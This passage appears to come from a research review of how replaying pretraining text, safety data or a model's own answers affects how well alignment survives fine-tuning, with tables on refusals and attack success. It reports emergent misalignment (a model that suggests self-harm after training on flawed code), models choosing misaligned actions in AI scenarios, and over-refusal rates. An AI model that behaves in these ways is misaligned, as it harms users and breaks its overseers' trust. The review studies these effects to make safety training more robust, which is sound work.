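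The exact size of the difference is uncertain. The late-replay result comes from a separate, earlier run that did not continue from the mixed-replay model, and the paper gives two murder rates for that run, 0.353 and 0.48. Scores can also drift between testing sessions. A gap of 0.083 between two models shrank to 0.002 when de la Fuente and Conmy tested them together. But none of these problems is large enough to explain the difference between 0.04 and 0.41. The mixed-replay result is an average of three training runs, and a single run that updated all of the model's parameters gave a similar AM of 0.048.

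Timing probably matters because mixed training keeps repeating the alignment examples, which can reverse any loss of alignment. The replayed answers also came from Qwen before its alignment fine-tuning, so late replay trained the model to answer as it did before that fine-tuning. Web pages contain no such answers, so adding web pages late might do less harm.

Changing who wrote the replayed answers had a different effect from changing when the model saw them. In the mixed schedule, the choice of author affected the model's ability much more than its trained behaviour. In another single run, de la Fuente and Conmy mixed in Claude Sonnet's answers to the same 2,956 instructions. AM stayed at about 1%, but GPQA accuracy was 39%, compared with 72% for Qwen's own answers.

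Much of the drop in GPQA accuracy came from questions that the model didn't finish answering. In the run that updated all parameters, the model trained only on alignment data gave a final answer to about 71% of the questions, compared with 98% for the original Qwen. Mixed replay raised this to 96%. The alignment-only model was also less accurate on the questions it did finish, so replay repaired more than the failure to finish.

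### Ordinary conversations as a separate later stage

De la Fuente and Conmy then tested two models released by the Model-Spec Midtraining team. Both had received the alignment fine-tuning, but one had first trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy. Both then trained on everyday instructions paired with Qwen's own answers.

Again, GPQA accuracy recovered and AM rose. At the worst point, the model with only the alignment fine-tuning had lost 88% of its improvement in AM, compared with 39% for the model first trained on the documents. These figures come from one run per model, but they suggest that what a model learns before alignment training can make the effects of that training last longer.

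After alignment with LoRA, continuing to train the same added parameters eroded the behaviour more than training a new set or updating the whole model at a low learning rate. This may be because the first set holds the new behaviour, so changing it affects that behaviour most directly, but the experiment did not test this.

### Plain text after alignment

Late replay in these experiments consisted of conversations. Studies that train on plain text after alignment mostly use it to teach the model a new language or subject, and the earliest of them used Llama 2, which is now several generations old.

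That early work includes Li and Lee's experiment, in which training Llama-2-7b-chat on Chinese text brought back some toxicity and lowered truthfulness. Knowledge changed much less, so a developer who tested only knowledge would have missed these harms. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 49.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and from 32.9% to 33.4% on a Chinese equivalent. Scores on two English reasoning tests fell by 1.6 and 1.0 points.

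Li and Lee also tried to protect the model by freezing parts of it. Chinese toxicity was 7.12 with the first ten layers frozen and 4.69 with the last ten frozen, compared with 5.74 when the whole model could change, so neither helped much. A method that only rescales some of the model's internal signals kept toxicity at 0.11 or 0.17, depending on the learning rate. However, those models still answered at least 95% of Chinese prompts in English, so they stayed safe largely because they had changed very little.

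More recent models show the same pattern. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2025) trained the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 Instruct on 200 million tokens of one language (Nepali, Kyrgyz, Amharic, Hausa or Igbo). The training text did not use the chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the assistant's answer. The table gives English scores before and after this training, averaged over the five languages. Higher scores are better.

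| Test in English | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following precise instructions | 67.5 | 45.6 | 76.3 | 44.8 |
| School mathematics | 79.6 | 60.8 | 85.3 | 74.0 |
| Safety | 85.1 | 79.7 | 82.1 | 73.7 |
| Reading comprehension | 88.0 | 84.2 | 89.7 | 89.2 |

Relative to the aligned models' scores, instruction following fell by about a third in the smaller model and two fifths in the larger one, while safety fell by 6% and 10% respectively. The comparison has no scores for the OLMo 2 base models, so it cannot show what share of the original safety gain was lost.

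The damage tends to grow with the amount of text. When Yamaguchi and colleagues trained the 7B model on only 20 million tokens of Igbo, it scored 64.5 for instruction following and 83.5 for safety, much closer to its original scores. *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) reports a similar trend for Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model's largest drop on an instruction-following test was 5.7 points after 100 million new tokens and 10 points after a billion. Ten times as much text less than doubled the drop, so much of the harm may come early in training.

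Training on new subjects can also weaken aligned behaviour. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) continued pretraining Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on legal text. The models then answered legal questions more accurately, both from memory and when the prompt supplied all the evidence, but they became worse at declining to answer when some of the evidence was missing. Admitting a lack of evidence is part of a model's honesty, and a test of legal knowledge alone would not reveal this loss.

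### Adding the alignment change last

If later text erodes alignment, a developer could reverse the order and align the model after it has learned the new language. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, tried a cheap version of this with Llama 2, and their experiment is now also mainly of historical interest. They did not repeat the alignment training. They took the difference between the weights of Meta's chat model and those of its base model, and added it to a base model that had since learned Chinese:

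θ_new = θ_Chinese + (θ_chat − θ_base)

Their Chinese training had two parts, 3.1 billion tokens of general text and then about 80,000 instructions with answers from GPT-4. One model started from the base version of Llama 2 13B and another from the chat version. For a third, the team trained the base version on Chinese and then added the difference between the original chat and base weights. The table gives the rate of unsafe answers, averaged over seven categories with 200 prompts each, and GPT-4's rating of the answers to ordinary questions.

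| Procedure | Unsafe answers | Rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, then Chinese training | 21.4% | 6.13 |
| Chat model, then Chinese training | 7.9% | 6.46 |
| Base model, then Chinese training, then the chat difference | 3.4% | 7.37 |

Adding the chat difference last cut the unsafe rate by 18.0 points. Starting from the chat model cut it by 13.5 points, three quarters as much, but improved the quality of ordinary answers only about a quarter as much as adding the difference last did. The Chinese training therefore seems to have erased more of the chat model's helpfulness than of its safety. In one example, the chat model with Chinese training failed to recall a phrase the user asked it to remember, perhaps because the Chinese instructions included only single exchanges.

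The comparison is more informative than it looks. Write Δ_base for the change that the Chinese training makes to the base model, and Δ_chat for the change it makes to the chat model. Starting from the chat model then gives

θ_chat + Δ_chat

while adding the difference last gives

θ_base + Δ_base + (θ_chat − θ_base) = θ_chat + Δ_base

If the Chinese training changed both models in the same way, the two results would be identical. Apart from chance variation between runs, any gap between them must come from the difference between Δ_chat and Δ_base. So training on the same text changes an aligned model differently from a base model, and part of that change works against the alignment. This inference from the formula fits the idea of elasticity, but it does not establish why the two changes differ.

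Language switching does not explain the gap in safety, because all three models answered at least 99.9% of the safety prompts in Chinese. In another version of the experiment, the team added the chat difference without first training on Chinese instructions. That model answered only 62.6% of the safety prompts in Chinese, so its low unsafe rate of 6.1% partly reflects English answers. GPT-3.5 rated the safety of all the answers, without human judges.

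### Plain format or new content?

None of these studies replayed old data. They trained models on plain text with no conversations, but the text was also in a new language or on a specialised subject. Either the format or the content could have caused the damage, and ordinary pretraining replay has only the format in common with these studies.

The format of the training data can do harm by itself. For *The Future of Facts* (2026), researchers taught instruction-tuned models new facts, one sentence at a time. Training on the bare sentences strongly degraded the models' ability to follow instructions, so the team instead presented each of the same sentences as a user's message to keep the models in their chat format. However, the bare sentences were an early attempt, and the paper does not present this as a controlled comparison.

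Training on new content can harm a model even when the format stays the same. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, taught models new languages with and without some English text in the mixture. Without English, the models soon lost much of their ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt, and their parameters changed a lot. Including English did not affect how well the models predicted text in the new language, but it was critical for using that language on practical tasks. Learning from examples in the prompt is not an aligned behaviour, though, so the result does not show that English text would have preserved refusals.

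Even both together need not cause much damage. Yamaguchi and colleagues developed a method that uses 500 instruction examples to find the half of the columns in the model's weight matrices that matter most for its existing abilities, then freezes them. With this method, the 7B model scored 85.0 for safety and 66.9 for instruction following after the language training, almost the same as before. It also did better on all the tests in the new languages than a model whose weights could all change. How much alignment the model lost when learning from plain text in a new language therefore depended heavily on which parameters the training changed.

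A more direct test would be to train an aligned model on a sample of its own pretraining text, in a separate stage, and measure refusals before and after. OLMo 2 would suit this because its developers have documented its training data. Refusals would probably fall less than after training on a new language, since the model already predicts such text well. But the text would have to match the original closely, because a substitute corpus made forgetting worse in Marek and colleagues' experiment.

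### Web text just before alignment

Web text can also affect alignment when it comes first. *Similar Models Learn Differently* trained two copies of OLMo-2-1B on the same two 500-million-token blocks of pretraining text, in opposite orders. One block was filtered web text, and the other was safety text, which contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. Both copies then had the same supervised training, which included refusals, and the same DPO on general preferences.

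DPO weakened refusals in both copies. Averaged over three tests, the refusal rate fell by 20.9 points when the safety text came last and by 35.9 points when the web text came last. The larger drop is close to that of models trained only on web text, so placing web text between the safety text and the alignment stage removed most or all of the protection. Testing before DPO would not have revealed this risk, because the models then refused at nearly the same rate whichever text came last.

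The safety-text model also kept its advantage when compared with a model that had received no extra text. This suggests that the safety text made refusals more durable, and that the advantage did not come only from web text making them more fragile.

Models that saw safety text last also refused more harmless requests, and the protection may not extend to large training runs. Ending with a block of safety text rather than web text gave an advantage of 9.1 points when the block followed 49 billion tokens of pretraining. The advantage fell to 3.0 points after 504 billion tokens, with wide variation between runs, and to about 0.5 after 4 trillion. A developer with a long pretraining run would presumably need a much larger block of safety text to get the same effect.

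### Alignment data during pretraining

A developer can also spread some of the post-training data through pretraining. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained models on C4 web text, post-trained them on either music data or Flan's instructions, and then fine-tuned them on another subject to see what the models forgot. In some runs, the pretraining data included up to one full pass of the post-training data. For the models with 135 million parameters, this was at most about 3% of the pretraining tokens.

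In one set of experiments, every model was trained on music until it stopped improving. Early exposure to music then made almost no difference to how well the models predicted new music data. But after further fine-tuning on chemistry, the models with more early exposure forgot less of the music.

The runs with early exposure also used more music data in total, which could explain the benefit. Feng and colleagues therefore fixed the total at one pass and moved different shares of it into pretraining. Moving more of the data made the models worse at music immediately after post-training, but better after the chemistry stage. A developer who judged the models before release would have put all the music data in post-training, even though moving some of it into pretraining gave better results after later fine-tuning.

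They explain the benefit with a simplified two-layer linear network. Some of its features are useful only for the post-training data, and others are shared with web text and the final task. The network learns a feature in pretraining only if its signal is strong enough. If a specialised feature has strength β and the post-training data makes up a share α of the pretraining mixture, the signal is αβ, which can be enough even when α is small. If α is zero, the feature stays at zero during pretraining and, in this model, during post-training as well.

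A network without early exposure must therefore learn the new task by changing the shared features. Later fine-tuning changes those features again and erases part of what the network learned. Specialised features survive because the final task doesn't use them, so its gradients don't change them. Real models do not separate features so neatly, and later fine-tuning data may well use the features that support refusals, in which case early exposure would protect those features less.

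The evidence from larger models is mostly favourable. Early exposure again helped 1-billion-parameter models retain music. It did not noticeably improve the trade-off between retaining Flan's instructions and learning the final task, but it helped with Tulu 3, a newer instruction mixture that includes safety data. Feng and colleagues also fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on chemistry and measured how much of its earlier instruction data it forgot. It forgot about four times less on examples already familiar to the base model, even among examples that the instruction-tuned model predicted equally well. This is a correlation, because they could not change OLMo's pretraining data.

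Feng and colleagues spread the data through all of pretraining and then trained on the same data again, whereas the order experiment used a single block of safety text followed by another 500 million tokens of web text. This difference may explain why early safety text gave little protection in the order experiment. In their work on alignment pretraining, Tice and colleagues found that adding their documents late in training could achieve most of the benefit, so developers may not need to spread alignment data through the whole run.

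Feng and colleagues also tested whether replay in the post-training stage would make the new skill last longer. In models with 135 million parameters, mixing in 1% web text improved the trade-off between retaining the skill and learning the final task, both with and without early exposure.

With 1 billion parameters, replay had little effect on that trade-off, whether web text made up 1% or 10% of the post-training data, though it still helped the models keep predicting web text well. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, preserved the new skill better than replay at this size. Combining replay with early exposure and dropout gave the best trade-off. All of these experiments measured prediction loss, so it is unknown whether refusals would follow the same pattern. A developer of a larger model might reasonably use replay during alignment to protect general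 ability, but has little reason to rely on it to make the alignment survive later fine-tuning.

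## Experiments on what is replayed

The reversal that de la Fuente and Conmy found with late replay may have come partly from the content of the replayed answers, not just their timing. If so, a developer could avoid some of the harm by choosing the text more carefully. OpenAI's team had suggested doing this by filtering toxic passages out of the pretraining mix and adding synthetic instructions to it.

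### Filtering the replayed text

No published experiment appears to have tested either suggestion on replayed text. A direct test would be to run PPO-ptx several times, changing only the replayed text, and compare the resulting models on bare sentence openings. OpenAI's replay cancelled the small improvement from RLHF on those prompts. The closest evidence comes from experiments that changed the pretraining data itself.

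*A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) tested the effects of filtering two pretraining corpora, C4 and the Pile. Removing toxic text made models generate less of it but also made them worse at recognising it. Filtering for quality also made recognition worse, and it unexpectedly made the models generate more toxic text. A developer therefore can't assume that a quality filter will make replayed text safer.

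Choosing which sources to replay might exclude much of the text that a toxicity filter would remove. The classifier in *Adding Instructions during Pretraining* (2023) labeled 18% of the samples in BookCorpus2, a collection of books, as toxic, compared with less than 1% in Wikipedia, GitHub and several scientific collections. However, replaying only the cleaner sources would probably do less to preserve the model's ability to write fiction.

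As an alternative to removing toxic text, the researchers in the same paper attached a toxicity score to each pretraining sample, either as a number or as an instruction in ordinary language, so that the model could learn which text was toxic. Labels like these could also help in a replay mix. By the overlap argument, toxic text does the most harm when it continues a context that also occurs in users' prompts. A label changes that context, so the model could keep predicting toxic passages after the label without becoming more likely to produce them elsewhere. This is an inference, because the experiments concerned pretraining rather than replay.

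There is also some evidence against filtering. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tested models pretrained on C4 mixed with varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for toxic posts. Base models trained on more 4chan text were more toxic, but after the models were steered away from toxicity, those trained on more 4chan text were less toxic, up to a point. The paper proposes that the 4chan text gives a model a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which makes the model easier to correct.

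This objection is probably weaker for replay than for pretraining. By the time alignment training starts, the model has already trained on a great deal of toxic text, and a small replay sample adds little. But if the sample contains no toxic text, it doesn't directly preserve the model's ability to recognise such text. A developer who filters the mix should therefore test whether the model still recognises toxic text, as well as whether it generates it.

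### Unformatted text and the model's own conversations

Researchers have tested the format and authorship of replayed text more directly. Shi and colleagues taught new facts to three small assistants, SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini. Each model learned from 9,600 questions and answers, about energy and engineering in one run and about recent biomedical articles in another.

Without replay, the models imitated the short answers in the new data. The median length of their responses to IFEval's instruction-following prompts fell from 190 words to 20. One prompt asked for a letter, all in lowercase, urging a friend to vote. After the biomedical training, SmolLM3 answered with a single sentence that began with a capital letter.

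The replay runs minimised

L = L_new + λ L_replay

where L_new is the loss on the new facts and λ, set to 0.25, is the replay weight. Each training step used equal numbers of new and replayed sequences. Shi and colleagues compared these kinds of replay:

- **InstructReplay:** The original model answers 9,600 general instructions before training. A KL penalty then keeps the new model's predictions on those answers close to the original predictions.
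- **Hard replay:** The replayed answers are the same, but the model trains to predict their tokens and has no KL penalty.
- **Gold replay:** The model trains to predict the answers that came with the instruction dataset, which it did not write.
- **BOS replay:** The original model receives only the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) marker, which normally opens a document, and writes whatever follows. The KL penalty applies to this text.

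BOS replay is the closest of these to pretraining replay. Marek and colleagues, who introduced it, found that Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct still responded to the BOS marker with text such as the title of a clinical trial, an essay about Cinderella and some Python code, even though its developers had trained it to hold conversations.

The table shows how much each score changed from the original model, in percentage points, averaged over the three models and two subjects. The last column is the average decline, with any gain counted as zero.

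| Replay | Instructions | Mathematics | Reasoning | Knowledge | Code | Average decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −44.9 | −28.0 | −36.0 | −0.4 | −30.5 | 28.1 |
| BOS | −14.2 | −6.2 | −6.2 | −0.8 | −15.9 | 9.2 |
| Gold | −7.4 | −4.3 | −6.7 | −5.3 | −10.9 | 7.5 |
| Hard | −4.0 | −0.3 | +0.8 | −0.9 | −5.7 | 3.1 |
| InstructReplay | −2.6 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −1.3 | −1.0 | 2.4 |

All the models learned about the same number of new facts. BOS replay prevented about two thirds of the loss in instruction following, even though the replayed text contained no chat formatting. Text that resembles pretraining data can therefore help preserve behaviour learned in alignment training.

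This result is less reassuring about replaying ordinary web text, because the assistant model generated the BOS text and the KL penalty discouraged departures from its original predictions. Neither the text nor the loss pushed the model toward behaving like a base model.

### Why the author of the text matters

A short calculation shows why the author makes a difference. At a given point in the replayed text, let q be the current model's probabilities for the next token, q₀ the original model's, and g the frequencies with which each token follows in the replayed data. The gradient with respect to the model's raw scores, called logits, is

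- q − q₀ for the KL penalty
- q − q₀ on average for next-token training on the original model's own text
- q − g on average for next-token training on anyone else's text

At the start of fine-tuning, q equals q₀, so the first two gradients are zero on average and replay has no effect until the new data moves the model. The third gradient is q₀ − g, which is usually not zero. If the original model starts an answer with a certain word 70% of the time and answers in the dataset do so 40% of the time, replay lowers the model's probability for that word from the first step. Shi and colleagues derive the results for the KL penalty and the model's own text, and the result for other text follows from the same algebra.

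This could explain why gold replay caused more than twice as much forgetting as hard replay, which used the same instructions and the same loss. Gold replay was especially bad for SmolLM3, whose knowledge score fell by 18.2 points in one subject and 12.3 in the other. No other method lowered any model's knowledge score by more than 4.6 points.

Next-token training on real pretraining text can still prevent forgetting when the model already predicts that text well. Marek and colleagues pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on 30 billion tokens of educational web text, then fine-tuned it on mathematics. Replaying the original corpus with the next-token loss prevented forgetting almost as well as the KL penalty did. In their Llama experiment, by contrast, the replayed text came from another model's corpus, and next-token training on it increased forgetting.

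Replaying an aligned model's own pretraining corpus probably falls between these cases, because alignment training may have changed the model's predictions of that text. A KL penalty toward the aligned model would not pull it back toward its pre-alignment predictions, but it also would not restore any ability that alignment training had already damaged.

Shi and colleagues' general tests resemble the replayed instructions, which covered instruction following, academic questions, mathematics, code and translation, so the tests may favour the methods that replay conversations. They also chose λ for InstructReplay using only two of the six combinations of model and subject. Raising λ to 4 made Qwen3 forget slightly less but learn a quarter fewer new facts. If the new stage were alignment training, a loss like that would be dilution. They did not test safety, so refusals might respond differently.

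### Which conversations protect a model

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether general conversations can protect a model from harmful training data. Emergent misalignment occurs when training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave worse across a broad range of situations. In earlier work, a model that learned to write code with hidden security flaws also suggested self-harm in reply to everyday questions.

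Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned models on datasets that cause this problem and mixed in harmless conversations, in amounts from 1% to 50%. Randomly chosen conversations gave only moderate protection and made the models' answers less coherent, especially in large amounts. The researchers observed that conversations written by other models tended to reduce coherence, which fits the difference between gold and hard replay.

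They then selected conversations with a score,

s = (L_mis − L_al) / (L_al + ε)

where L_mis is the average loss per token that deliberately misaligned models have on the answer, L_al is the aligned model's loss on it, and ε is a small constant that stops a very low L_al from dominating the ranking. If the misaligned models have a loss of 2 on an answer and the aligned model has a loss of 1, the score is close to 1. If both losses are the same, the score is zero.

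Many of the highest-scoring answers were refusals, because misaligned models often fail to refuse. Training on a selection full of refusals made the models give incoherent answers to general questions more often, so Kaczér and colleagues removed the refusals. Training on the remaining high-scoring conversations gave the best overall results of any method they tested.

An aligned model and a misaligned one would probably predict web text, such as a page about bridges, roughly equally well, so the page would score near zero. This suggests that replaying it would do little to keep the model aligned, but would not favour the misaligned model either. However, Kaczér and colleagues did not score web text, and a difference in loss doesn't fully determine how training on a passage changes behaviour.

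### Safety examples and two ways to replay them

How replayed safety examples affect refusals depends heavily on the loss. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado isolated this by replaying the same 500 safety examples in different ways while fine-tuning on new tasks. Their full objective was

L = CE(task) + β CE(replay) + α MSE(replay logits)

CE is cross-entropy, the usual next-token loss. The β term trains the model on the responses supplied with the safety examples. The α term penalises the mean squared error (MSE) between the model's logits and the starting model's logits on those examples. Setting each coefficient to 0 or 1 gives four kinds of training.

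Of the 500 examples, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless but suspicious-looking request with a helpful answer. The table gives results after training on code, German summaries and science questions in sequence, averaged over three task orders. The starting models were instruction-tuned assistants, although the paper calls them "base".

| Model | Training | Attack success | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, OR-Bench |
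|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Starting model | 52.1% | 4.8% | 13.0% |
| | No replay | 69.6% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| | Supplied responses | 1.0% | 28.0% | 66.4% |
| | Matching logits | 46.7% | 7.9% | 18.1% |
| | Both | 7.1% | 17.3% | 60.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | Starting model | 5.8% | 4.8% | 72.4% |
| | No replay | 38.3% | 3.5% | 11.1% |
| | Supplied responses | 1.2% | 24.9% | 77.2% |
| | Matching logits | 4.9% | 4.5% | 74.9% |
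| | Both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 72.3% |

Fine-tuning without replay made both models refuse fewer harmful and harmless requests. Training on the supplied responses made them refuse more of both, and it moved Mistral's refusal rates much further from their starting values than matching logits did.

Llama showed the same pattern, but its attack success and OR-Bench scores had less room to change. The downside of the supplied responses was clearer on XSTest, where over-refusal rose from 4.8% to 24.9%. With logit matching, it was 4.5%.

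Matching the starting model preserves its faults, so whether it is desirable depends on what they are. Mistral still answered nearly half of the harmful requests, and Llama still refused about three quarters of the difficult harmless ones. Training on supplied responses can correct a weak starting model, but it can easily make the model refuse harmless requests too. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) likewise reports that adding too many safety examples during fine-tuning can have this effect.

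The balance between harmful and harmless requests also matters. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado tried equal numbers of each for Mistral in two task orders, using both replay losses. Over-refusal on OR-Bench fell by 11 and 15 points, while attack success rose by 6 and 1 points.

None of these differences showed up in scores on the new tasks. For example, Mistral's final code score was between 53.2 and 54.1 under all four kinds of training. The model's internal activations also predicted safety poorly. Matching logits kept the direction associated with refusal almost unchanged in Mistral, with a cosine similarity of 0.976 to the original, where 1 means the same direction. Training on supplied responses reduced the similarity to 0.718, yet that model gave far fewer harmful answers.

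A smaller check on Gemma-2-9B, in a single task order, showed a similar contrast between the two losses. Automatic judges produced all the safety scores, and the requests were not adapted to each model's defences. The experiment also didn't vary the number of replayed examples, so it doesn't show how few would be enough.

### Safety data that made models less safe

Even data labelled as safety data can weaken refusals. *GR-SAP* fine-tuned four aligned models on mathematics, common-sense and medical questions, with safety examples making up 10% of the training data. It compared two public safety datasets, AEGIS and BeaverTails, with examples each model had generated itself. Unsafe answers in the self-generated examples were first rewritten as safe ones. The table gives the rate of harmful answers, averaged over five tasks.

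| Replayed safety data | OLMo 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2.5 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95% | 6.28% | 16.41% | 45.54% |
| AEGIS | 2.53% | 3.62% | 11.78% | 12.81% |
| BeaverTails | 14.01% | 31.60% | 42.21% | 43.42% |
| Self-generated and revised | 0.50% | 0.58% | 10.70% | 13.68% |

Replaying BeaverTails greatly increased harmful answers in three of the four models, and the paper attributes this to low-quality or noisy examples. Replaying AEGIS reduced harmful answers in three models but slightly increased them in OLMo 2. OLMo 2 was the only model whose original alignment data was public, and replaying that data gave a harmful-answer rate of 0.60%, about the same as replaying the self-generated examples.

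For Llama 3, most of the benefit came from revising the unsafe answers. Replaying the raw self-generated data gave a rate of harmful answers of 5.91%, hardly better than no replay. Removing the unsafe answers lowered the rate to 4.99%, and rewriting them lowered it to 0.58%. Replaying the model's own answers is therefore a good way to preserve its behaviour, but it also preserves the model's mistakes unless someone corrects them.

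For these results, the researchers measured only harmful answers and accuracy on the new tasks, not over-refusal. In one of their examples of an unsafe answer, Llama 3 agreed to describe a murder scene for a crime novel. Many developers would want a model to help with that request, so some of the apparent gain in safety may be over-refusal.

### What a pull toward pretraining would restore

If later training pulls an aligned model back toward its pretraining, its behaviour afterwards should depend on what the pretraining data contained. Two projects changed that data and then trained the aligned models further on harmless tasks. Neither tested replaying pretraining data during alignment, but both show whether the model's behaviour moves back toward what it learned in pretraining.

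Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI. They then asked each model to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in short scenarios, such as an AI designing its successor. The table shows the rate of misaligned choices before any assistant training. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the first column but not those in the second.

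| Pretraining data | Covered scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding aligned documents worked much better than removing text about AI. The difference persisted after identical supervised training and DPO. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time on scenarios those documents covered, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text.

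Tice and colleagues then fine-tuned the aligned models on 728 million tokens of Python tasks and multiple-choice questions. The models stayed near the misalignment rates they had reached after alignment training. The team had at first believed, based on a shorter run, that the models were returning to the rates they had before alignment training, but longer training did not support this.

This experiment comes close to late replay because the multiple-choice questions were from midtraining, but the team had rewritten them as conversations, so they lacked the format of pretraining text. A reversal would also have been hard to see in the model trained on ordinary web text. Its misalignment rate was only 45% before alignment training and 34% afterward with the helpful prompt, while choosing randomly between the two options would give 50%. The test also measured which option the model chose in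 a described scenario, which is different from whether it refuses a harmful request.

In another experiment, Tice and colleagues trained a pretrained model on 1 billion more tokens, half of them documents about aligned AI and half text replayed from midtraining. After later assistant training, the model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on documents about aligned AI throughout pretraining. The documents therefore had a large effect even when half the tokens were replayed. They did not train a version without the replayed half, so replay may still have weakened the effect somewhat.

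### A return to harmful answers after mathematics training

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that models reverted much more toward their earlier behavior. They pretrained models with 1.7 billion parameters on either ordinary data or data with several safety changes. Before instruction training, the attack success rate was 44% for the standard model and 11% for the safety-pretrained one. Instruction training that included refusals then greatly lowered both rates.

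Fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with no harmful content, then raised the standard model's attack success rate to 38.8%, close to the 44% measured before instruction training. The safety-pretrained model's rate rose only slightly, to about 8%. The comparison with the 44% is approximate, because the base models were tested on completing harmful passages and the later models on answering harmful requests.

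Maini and colleagues also introduced the safety changes one at a time and measured attack success after the mathematics training.

| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary data | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Harmful text rewritten with explanations of its risks | 33.6% |
| Refusals of harmful requests also added | 25.1% |
| Moral education also added | 20.0% |
| Harmful passages also tagged | About 8% |

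These figures fit the idea that fine-tuning partly restores what a model learned in pretraining. However, the cleanest pretraining data did not produce the safest model. Maini and colleagues suggest that this is because a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

The result may differ from Tice and colleagues' because the two teams measured different behaviours. Refusing a harmful request means withholding an answer, and training on mathematics problems rewards a model for always giving one. The scenarios about AI required a choice between two actions, and training on Python or multiple-choice questions would not obviously make a model more likely to choose the misaligned one. The models, the amount of fine-tuning and the original safety training also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

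The experiment with only the safest text suggests that filtering replayed text may not be enough. Removing harmful passages might make a model less likely to continue a toxic passage, but it would not give the model any examples of refusing. Rewritten passages and refusals reduced harmful answers when included in pretraining, so synthetic instructions look more promising for replay than filtering alone.

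## Developers' reports: how the mixing ratio is chosen

A developer who mixes pretraining text into alignment training must choose how much text to use and how heavily to weight it. Published recipes include some starting values, but these differ enormously, and the reports seldom include the comparisons that led to them.

### Settings that developers disclosed

The clearest warning from a developer that replay can weaken alignment comes from Alibaba's *Qwen Technical Report* (Bai, Bai and colleagues, 2023). The company added a pretraining loss to RLHF to reduce the alignment tax on its early Qwen chat models. Too large a coefficient on that loss considerably hindered alignment to the reward model and compromised the final alignment, while too small a coefficient barely reduced the tax. The loss was effective only when the team used far more pretraining data than RLHF data.

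The toy calculation with one shared context would predict this, but the report gives no coefficient, data ratio or reward curve. So the harmful coefficient could have been twice the best value or 100 times it, and the damage could have been dilution or reversal.

Alibaba's other results do not settle this. When annotators compared answers to 300 Chinese instructions, the 14-billion-parameter model with RLHF did much better than the version with only supervised training. The comparison did not include a model with RLHF but no pretraining loss. On public tests, the 14-billion-parameter chat model scored lower than its base model in school mathematics (59.3 against 61.3) and higher in coding (43.9 against 32.3). The report does not make clear whether that chat model had been through RLHF, so supervised training could explain both changes.

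The replayed text may also have differed from ordinary web pages. Alibaba screened its pretraining data for offensive content and added high-quality instruction data. If the replay came from the same mixture, it included some examples of following instructions.

With Alibaba's reward model, a KL penalty was enough to stop alignment training from lowering scores on tests of common sense and reading comprehension, but not on tests of code or mathematics. OpenAI's KL penalty did not fully restore reading comprehension scores, but the two companies used different models, reward models and pretraining data, so both results may be right.

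The developers of InternLM2, a Chinese open model, disclosed their numbers. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) says they followed OpenAI's method, but their settings were very different.

| Model | Weight on pretraining loss | Pretraining data relative to RLHF data | KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's PPO-ptx, 2022 | 27.8 | 8 times as many examples | 0.02 |
| Qwen, 2023 | Not given | Much more, with no figure | 0.04 |
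| InternLM2, 2024 | 0.5 | About half as much | 0.01 |

InternLM2's data ratio conflicts with Alibaba's advice to use far more pretraining data. InternLM2's developers reported the values they used without comparing them with others, so their results don't show whether the replay helped.

### Why the weight and the amount are separate settings

The weights in the table are hard to compare because they depend on how the training code measures each loss. For a passage of 2,000 tokens, a weight of 0.5 on the total loss has the same effect as a weight of 1,000 on the average loss per token. The relative influence of a replay weight also depends on the scale of the reward, and halves if a developer doubles every reward.

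The amount of replayed text has a different effect. Suppose each update uses m passages, and the code averages their gradients before multiplying by γ. The update is then

RLHF gradient + γ × (average gradient of the m passages)

Using more passages per answer therefore makes the replay term less noisy but not stronger. The noise is proportional to 1/√m, so going from four passages to eight reduces it by 29%, and going from four to 32 reduces it by 65%.

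OpenAI chose eight passages per answer as a compromise between this noise and training time. A run of 256,000 answers therefore used about two million passages.

If the code sums the passage gradients instead of averaging them, doubling the amount of text also doubles the pull toward pretraining. Alibaba found that replay needs much more data but did not say which method it used, so the extra data could have helped by reducing noise, strengthening the pull or making the text more varied.

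Even the replay fraction is ambiguous, because not every sampled token counts toward the loss. *Beyond Data Schedule* (2026), a study of pretraining mixtures, reports the share of mathematics both among the sampled tokens and among those that counted toward the loss. When mathematics made up 50% of the sampled tokens, it made up only 43.58% of the tokens that counted. At a nominal 12.5%, it made up 9.93%.

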